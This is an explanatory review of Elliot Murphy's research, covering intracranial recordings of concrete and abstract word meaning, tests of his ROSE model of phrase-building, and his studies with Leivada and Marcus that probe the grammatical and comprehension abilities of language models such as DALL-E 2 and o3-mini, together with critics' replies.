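The 2026 study in *PLOS Biology* revisits a subject close to that of Murphy's thesis, words that can refer to different kinds of thing. Nineteen patients read 240 single words and pressed a button to show whether each named something they could touch, taste, smell or hear. A third of the words were concrete, a third abstract and a third "midscale", such as "profit" and "corporation". "Corporation", for example, can refer to a legal entity that can be sued or to a building next to a library.

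The task was hard for patients, who classified 67% of the concrete words and 77% of the abstract words correctly. The researchers excluded three further people who did no better than chance. Concrete words produced more high gamma activity than abstract words in most of the regions where the two differed. The difference began at about 250 milliseconds on the underside of the temporal lobe and at about 400 milliseconds in frontal cortex.

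Murphy and colleagues then trained a program, called a decoder, to tell concrete words from abstract ones by the pattern of high gamma activity. Its median score across patients peaked at 66% about 650 milliseconds after the word appeared, and the best score for any patient was 87%, where guessing would give 50%. They call these scores accuracy, but according to their methods the scores are areas under the curve. A score of 66% therefore means that the decoder would rank a random concrete word as more concrete than a random abstract one 66% of the time. This shows that high gamma activity carries information about concreteness, although in a typical patient the decoder often gets a single word wrong.

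For midscale words, high gamma activity mostly did not depend on which button the patient pressed. The researchers take this as a sign that the brain has a stable representation of such a word, whatever the person decides about it. As support for this, they compared the decoder's estimates, on a scale from 1 (abstract) to 5 (concrete), with two predictions: that midscale words always score 3, or that they score 1 or 5 depending on the patient's answer. The estimates were closer to 3 in all ten patients tested.

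That comparison is biased towards the first prediction. A decoder that had learned nothing about midscale words and always gave 3 would have a squared error of 0 under the first prediction and 4 under the second. The researchers acknowledge this imbalance and advise caution. The lack of a difference between the two answers is better evidence, but the study could have missed a small difference.

Five of the patients also did the task with stimulation, using only clearly concrete and clearly abstract words that they had already classified correctly. The researchers applied a current on a random half of the trials, for the one second that the word was on the screen. The patients did not know which trials these were.

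Accuracy fell when the researchers stimulated four sites on the underside of the temporal lobe or three frontal sites. The model coefficients for these drops were −0.81 for the temporal sites and −1.31 for the frontal ones. If these are on the usual log-odds scale, the odds of a correct answer fell to about 44% and 27% of their normal level. A patient who would otherwise get 90% right would then get about 80% right with temporal stimulation and 71% with frontal stimulation. Frontal stimulation impaired judgements about concrete words more than those about abstract ones.

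These results show that the current interfered with the task, but not that it interfered with the processing of meaning. Stimulating every one of these sites had also disrupted reading, aloud or silently, in a clinical test of "narrative reading", so patients may have failed because they could not read the word. Murphy and colleagues accept that this may explain part of the effect, but point out that the patients mostly still gave an answer. However, someone who cannot read a word can still guess yes or no. Asking the same question about spoken words would help, because a patient who also failed that version would have a problem beyond reading.

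### How far the recordings test ROSE

None of the four Houston studies reports phase-amplitude coupling, which, according to ROSE, the brain uses to group words into phrases and remember them. The studies are mainly relevant to the Operation level, where ROSE predicts high gamma activity as the brain assembles features into units. High gamma activity rose when words formed a phrase, but it accompanies many kinds of local processing, so theories that give rhythms no special role would also predict this rise. The contacts also record from large groups of neurons, so the data don't show how single cells fire at the Representation level.

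The 2022 phrase study comes closest to testing the Structure level of ROSE, which predicts slow synchrony between temporal and frontal cortex as a phrase forms. According to the preprint, five of the eight patients with contacts in both posterior temporal and inferior frontal cortex showed stronger phase-locking (a steadier timing relation between the two sites) for phrases. Six of eight showed the same between posterior temporal cortex and the tip of the temporal lobe. But Murphy and colleagues used a signal from 3 to 50 Hz, which combines several frequency bands and leaves out most of delta, the most important band in ROSE.

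The other studies offer less support for his model. In the 2023 study, theta power in the hippocampus, a structure important for memory, rose after definitions that had an answer. This is consistent with a role for theta in memory, but power is a different measure from coupling. In the 2024 study, alpha power fell both when words formed a phrase and when agreement failed. Murphy and his co-authors relate this to his model, but earlier studies had found both rises and falls during phrase building, and they proposed their explanation after seeing the result. The 2026 study measured influence between regions only in the high gamma band. The Beijing team measured how consistently slow rhythms lined up across trials and named phase-amplitude coupling as a subject for future work.

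The Houston equipment takes 2,000 samples a second and records slow and fast rhythms together, so researchers could look for coupling between them in existing data. The tasks are less suitable for this. In the 2022 study, the second word began 800 milliseconds after the first, and a single delta cycle can last longer than that. In the definition task, words appeared at 2 Hz, which is within the delta band, so a delta rhythm might only reflect the timing of the words. A better test would use longer sentences with irregular timing, such as recordings of natural speech, in patients with electrode contacts in both temporal and frontal cortex.

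## Testing AI models with Evelina Leivada and Gary Marcus

Murphy thinks the brain has a dedicated way of building phrases inside phrases, and since 2022 he has tested whether AI models can handle such structure too. His main collaborators are Evelina Leivada, a linguist at the Universitat Autònoma de Barcelona, and Gary Marcus, a psychologist at New York University. Marcus is a well-known critic of deep learning, the training of large neural networks on large amounts of data. He published the article "Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall" in March 2022.

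Vittoria Dentella, now at the University of Pavia, and Fritz Günther, a psychologist at the Humboldt University of Berlin, brought experience in running and analysing experiments. They worked with Leivada, but not Murphy, on *Systematic testing of three Language Models reveals low language accuracy* (2023). Dentella and Leivada designed the tests, Dentella ran them and Günther analysed the data. The models often misjudged whether sentences were grammatical, and they tended to answer yes.

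### An essay and a test with pictures

In *Three ideas from linguistics that everyone in AI should know* (2022), Marcus and Murphy argued that language models lacked reference (a connection between words and the world), cognitive models (an updatable picture of what things exist and how those things are related) and compositionality. They blamed these gaps for the models' tendency to make things up. For example, when OpenAI asked its model InstructGPT why it is important to eat socks after meditating, the model cited the opinion of "some experts". Marcus and Murphy did not reject machine learning, since any system has to learn idioms such as "kicked the bucket" one by one, but they wanted systems that learn how structured groups of words map onto meanings.

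Leivada, Murphy and Marcus (2022; final version 2023) then tested compositionality in DALL-E 2, an OpenAI system that turns text into pictures. A picture shows fairly directly how a system has interpreted a sentence. The prompts covered eight features of grammar, including passives, negation and word order. When they asked for a dog chasing a man or a man chasing a dog, it was often unclear who was chasing whom. For "the man is drinking water and the woman is drinking orange juice", DALL-E 2 gave both people orange juice. A request for a woman without a handbag produced a woman with one.

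The three researchers concluded that these failures reflect a qualitative difference between human language and current AI. But a bad picture may also result from a problem with drawing. They acknowledged that it is unclear how many raters must agree before a picture counts as correct. Their comparison of DALL-E 2 with children relied on earlier studies that used other tasks. DALL-E 2 dates from 2022, so its mistakes are poor evidence about current image generators.

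### Comprehension questions for models and people

Some researchers had objected that judging grammaticality is a metalinguistic skill, which involves reasoning about language and not just using it. In the next study, *Testing AI on language comprehension tasks reveals insensitivity to underlying meaning*, Dentella, Günther and colleagues (2023) therefore asked simple questions about short texts. One text was "John deceived Mary and Lucy was deceived by Mary", and the question was whether Mary deceived Lucy. The final version appeared in *Scientific Reports* in 2024, with Murphy, Marcus and Leivada as co-authors.

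Seven models answered each of 40 questions six times, three times at any length and three times in one word. For comparison, 400 people each answered 20 questions three times. GPT-4 was the best model, with 83% correct, followed by Llama 2 and Falcon with 66%. As a group, the models did no better than chance. They also changed their answers. Even Falcon, the most consistent, gave the same answer all three times in only 83% of cases. Dentella and colleagues suggested that the models might lack a "compositional operator" for combining grammar and meaning.

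Rakshit, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *A Suite of LMs Comprehend Puzzle Statements as Well or Better*, challenged both the human and the model results in this comparison. They put the average human score in the original study at 90%. In their own test of 120 people, those who could see the text and the question together scored 85%, and those who saw the question only after the text had disappeared scored 73%. The reasoning models o1-mini and GPT-5 made no mistakes.

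Rakshit and colleagues consider the 73% figure closer to ordinary comprehension. However, the models could look back at the text, so 85% is the fairer comparison. People still did better than all seven original models by that standard, so the finding about the models of 2023 holds, although the gap was probably smaller than it seemed. Rakshit and colleagues had new raters check 840 of the models' longer answers, and they judged 191 originally marked wrong to be right and 54 originally marked right to be wrong.

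The finding is not evidence of a lasting limit on language models. If the task requires a compositional operator, OpenAI's o1-mini, released in September 2024, has either one or something that works just as well on this task.

### Twenty-six prompts for o3-mini

Murphy, Leivada and colleagues (2025) went back to questions about grammar and made them much harder in *Fundamental Principles of Linguistic Structure Are Not Represented by ChatGPT*. They tested o3-mini-high, OpenAI's o3-mini with its reasoning effort set to "high". OpenAI released o3-mini on 31 January 2025, and the team posted a preprint, *Fundamental Principles of Linguistic Structure are Not Represented by o3*, on 15 February. Raquel Montero, also in Barcelona, joined the five original authors for the version that *Biolinguistics* published in December 2025.

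Both titles are too broad. In 2025, the team tested one small model, o3-mini, which OpenAI marketed for its low cost and speed. GPT-5 had been available for four months when the final version came out, and newer models have since far surpassed o3-mini.

The model did well on the first seven of the 26 prompts, which included counting the letter "r" in "strawberry" and judging "Dogs dogs dog dog dogs". That sentence is grammatical because "dog" can also be a verb meaning "follow":

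- **Structure:** [Dogs [dogs dog]] [dog dogs]
- **Meaning:** Dogs that other dogs follow, follow dogs.

The first three words form a noun phrase, the fourth is the main verb and the fifth is its object. Linguists often use such sentences, so a model could have learned the answer from its training text. The team's next prompt used an invented word, "glart", that could be a noun for an alien creature or a verb meaning "to please". "Glarts glarts glart glart glarts" has the same structure as the dog sentence, but the team added another "glarts" with no grammatical role. The model wrongly accepted the six-word version. It also accepted a version with three extra words and drew a tree that did not match it.

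Other prompts also caused problems:

- **"Escher sentences":** The model accepted "Fewer athletes have been to Beijing than I have". The sentence sounds fine but compares a number of athletes with nothing, since "I" is only one person.
- **A missing verb:** It accepted "The doctor the nurse the hospital had hired met John". The doctor, the nurse and the hospital each need a verb, and there are only two. Adding "admitted" after "hired" would repair the sentence.
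- **Errors on request:** When the team asked for an ungrammatical sentence, the model wrote one that was surreal but grammatical.
- **Copredication:** The team asked for sentences like "Lunch was delicious but took forever". Most of the answers were just metaphors, such as a plot "buried beneath layers of mystery".

One prompt listed 16 sentences to judge. The model rejected all 11 ungrammatical ones, but also three of the five that the team considered grammatical. It therefore scored 13 out of 16, while rejecting every sentence would have scored 11.

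The three sentences that the model wrongly rejected are unusual English. "Jimmy expected himself to win Saul" makes sense only if Saul is a prize, such as a pet or a robot. The model's stated reason for rejecting "John likes Mary's picture of himself" was that "John" is too far from "himself". This is close to the textbook rule that "himself" must refer to something within the same small stretch of structure, here "Mary's picture of himself". The model may have applied that rule to a sentence that some speakers accept anyway.

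In another test, the model sorted 24 sentences into four grades of acceptability. The correct grades came from published linguistics papers, including one of Murphy's. The model put only one of the ten borderline sentences in the "partially acceptable" grade, but the team also gave it credit for two others that it had called unacceptable for good reasons. The model accepted "The salmon was fast and delicious", which the team considers odd.

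### Would people do better?

Murphy and colleagues accept that their sample was small and that they had no human scores. The lack of human scores matters most for the Escher sentences and the missing verb, because people often miss these errors too. Linguists call the Escher effect a comparative illusion for that reason, and the 2024 study had already included the caveat that the missing verb "may go unnoticed".

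Rakshit and colleagues asked 120 participants to rate seven new sentences of the same kinds as the 2024 paper's grammar examples, which included both of these. For six of the seven, the average rating didn't match the linguists' judgment. The researchers counted any average above 3.5 as "grammatical", although the midpoint of their 1-to-7 scale is 4, so some of the mismatches may be slight. Still, people as well as AI models mistakenly accept such sentences.

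The 2024 paper's partial answer to this objection is that people can process such sentences correctly when they think again. OpenAI's "high" setting gives o3-mini extra time to reason, so a quick human rating may be too easy a standard. A fairer test would give people the same prompts, time to reflect and a request to explain their answers.

The wording of the prompts also matters. Rakshit and colleagues told GPT-4o and GPT-5.1 to answer as experts in generative syntax, and explained that a grammatical sentence is one that the rules of English can generate, however hard it is to understand. Each model then agreed with the linguists on five of the seven sentences. Murphy's team asked whether some sentences were "acceptable" and whether others were "grammatical", without explaining either word.

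### From wrong answers to a "resilient wall"

Murphy and colleagues draw a much larger conclusion from these results. They argue that deep learning is hitting a "stubbornly resilient wall", which more computing power alone will not overcome. Their argument has four parts:

1. The model succeeds when word order and word statistics are enough, and fails when a task depends on hierarchical structure.
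2. It therefore does not represent that structure reliably.
3. The weakness comes from a design based on predicting the next piece of text, so scaling up that design will not remove it.
4. A system with some structure built in is a more promising route to human-like language.

The successes and failures are less clearly divided than this suggests. The dog sentence has a hierarchical structure, and the model judged it correctly. It also rejected "What did you make the claim that Kyle bought?" Linguists usually say this sentence is ungrammatical because "what" cannot move out of a phrase like "the claim that Kyle bought". The model may have learned such examples from linguistics texts, but its successes do not obviously depend on word order alone.

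Some of the failures are also debatable. Murphy and colleagues described six chairs evenly spaced around a circular table and asked the model whether the chairs were more likely to be around the same table or not. The model correctly chose the same table, but they faulted it for not explaining how the chairs could be around different tables. They also asked for a paradox more sophisticated than any that exists, which they admit may have been unfair.

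A wrong answer about grammar does not prove that a model lacks grammatical structure. In *Large language models have learned to use language*, Lupyan (2025) points out that his five-year-old speaks well but cannot draw a syntax tree or explain why a sentence is ungrammatical. Murphy and colleagues accept that the bad trees may come from a problem with the drawing tool.

Another reason for caution is that a model's written answers can underestimate what it has learned. In the comprehension study, Llama 2 got 66% of the questions right when it had to produce answers. Rakshit and colleagues instead compared the probabilities it assigned to "Yes" and "No", and found that the correct word was more probable for every question.

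Murphy and colleagues reply that metalinguistic understanding requires a separate model of the world that language can update, and they do not think o3-mini has one. Even if they are right, the result would concern reasoning about language rather than linguistic structure itself, which is what their paper's title refers to. The 2024 study was meant to avoid that problem, and the newer models answer all of its questions correctly.

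The claim about computing power has the least support. To support it, the team would have needed to test several models trained with different amounts of computing power and find that scores stopped improving, but they tested only one model. Scores on the comprehension questions rose from chance in 2023 to perfect, which counts against a fixed limit. This does not show that computing power alone made the difference, because developers also changed how they train models to reason.

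As an alternative, the team proposes building in features such as constituent structure, possibly through neurosymbolic systems, which combine neural networks with explicit symbols and rules. They did not test any such system on the 26 prompts, so the study gives no evidence that one would do better.

### Murphy's critics and his replies

Murphy has defended these views against several researchers who give language models a larger role in linguistics. In April 2023 he debated Steven Piantadosi, who argues that modern language models refute Chomsky's approach to language. In the o3-mini paper, Murphy and colleagues reply, following Collins (2024), that a large enough neural network can approximate almost any pattern, so its success with language does not explain why human languages have the patterns they do. They compare language models to a Fourier series, a mathematical tool that can fit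 almost any curve without explaining it.

Futrell and Mahowald (2026) give a good answer to this argument in *You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!*. They argue that what a network learns easily matters more than what it could learn in principle. In an experiment they ran with Kallini and other colleagues (2024), models had more difficulty learning every "impossible" variant of English than English itself. If a model learns human-like languages more easily, its biases may be informative about language, even if it could eventually learn other kinds.

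Murphy also disagrees with Gašper Beguš and colleagues, who report that GPT-4 can recognise ambiguity and correct its own analyses, and that OpenAI's o1 can build sentences with clauses nested in the middle. He and his co-authors answer that the newer o3-mini could not reliably separate meaning from structure. But o3-mini was a small model, and newer models are not necessarily stronger. The two sets of results are also compatible, since a system can have an ability but use it unreliably.

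In *Dissociating language and thought in large language models* (2023), Mahowald, Ivanova and colleagues argue that models since GPT-2 have largely mastered the rules and patterns of English, which they call formal linguistic competence, even where their reasoning is poor. Murphy and colleagues say that models have not yet done so. They also doubt claims that OpenAI's models show signs of general intelligence, and prefer the view of a team at Apple that "sophisticated pattern matching" explains the models' behaviour better than formal reasoning does.

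Futrell and Mahowald object to what they call the "String Statistics Strawman", the assumption that a system trained on strings of words can learn only facts about strings. They note that children learn from sound, and nobody concludes that children can represent only sound. But they do not think language models replace linguistic theory.

They also cite two studies of networks that learned to turn statements into questions. In "The man who is tall is happy", the correct rule moves the main "is", not the first one. Networks in a 2018 study by McCoy and colleagues learned a rule based on word order. Ahuja and colleagues (2025) used the same data with a different training objective, and their models learned the correct, hierarchical rule. Together, the studies are better evidence than the 26 prompts on whether a network needs built-in symbols, because they compare two ways of training, but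 they cover only one rule.

Futrell and Mahowald tried one "glarts" prompt on 2026 versions of Claude and ChatGPT and judged the answers "linguistically excellent". Claude Opus 4.6 gave the answer Murphy's team had intended, with the caveat that the answer could change if the invented verb did not work like "please". This was not an exact rerun, because the five-word string they quote differs from the one in the published paper. They also say they do not generally endorse testing models with single prompts. Testing current models and people on all 26 prompts would show much more.

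Murphy's position is less absolute than the title of the o3-mini paper. He and his co-authors agree that a clever system might recover some syntax from text alone. They admit that generative linguists were poorly prepared to predict what language models could learn, partly because these linguists underestimated how much information individual words carry. They want linguists to use the models to study how statistics and symbols interact, as Murphy tries to do in ROSE.

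In *Unifying the structures of language in a neural population code*, published in *Neuron*, Nastase, Zada and colleagues (2026) question whether the symbols are needed. They argue that the brain and language models have arrived at a similar solution, in which each word or phrase corresponds to a pattern of activity across many units that changes with the context. Sound, grammar and meaning share the same patterns, so there is no separate system of rules. For example, English speakers say "drove her crazy" but not "drove her sad", and a model can learn this restriction the same way it learns the regular past tense. On this view, the brain would not need a separate operation such as Merge.

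In the o3-mini paper, Murphy and colleagues had already objected to the same kind of theory. They argue that a pattern of numbers encodes a sentence's structure only if one can explicitly recover the structure and manipulate it. Otherwise, the pattern matches the structure only loosely. Researchers can test this by changing a model's internal activity and checking whether its output changes as the structure predicts. Futrell and Mahowald say that such experiments already show hierarchical structure inside language models, although the models' analyses can be wrong and do not always generalise as people's do.
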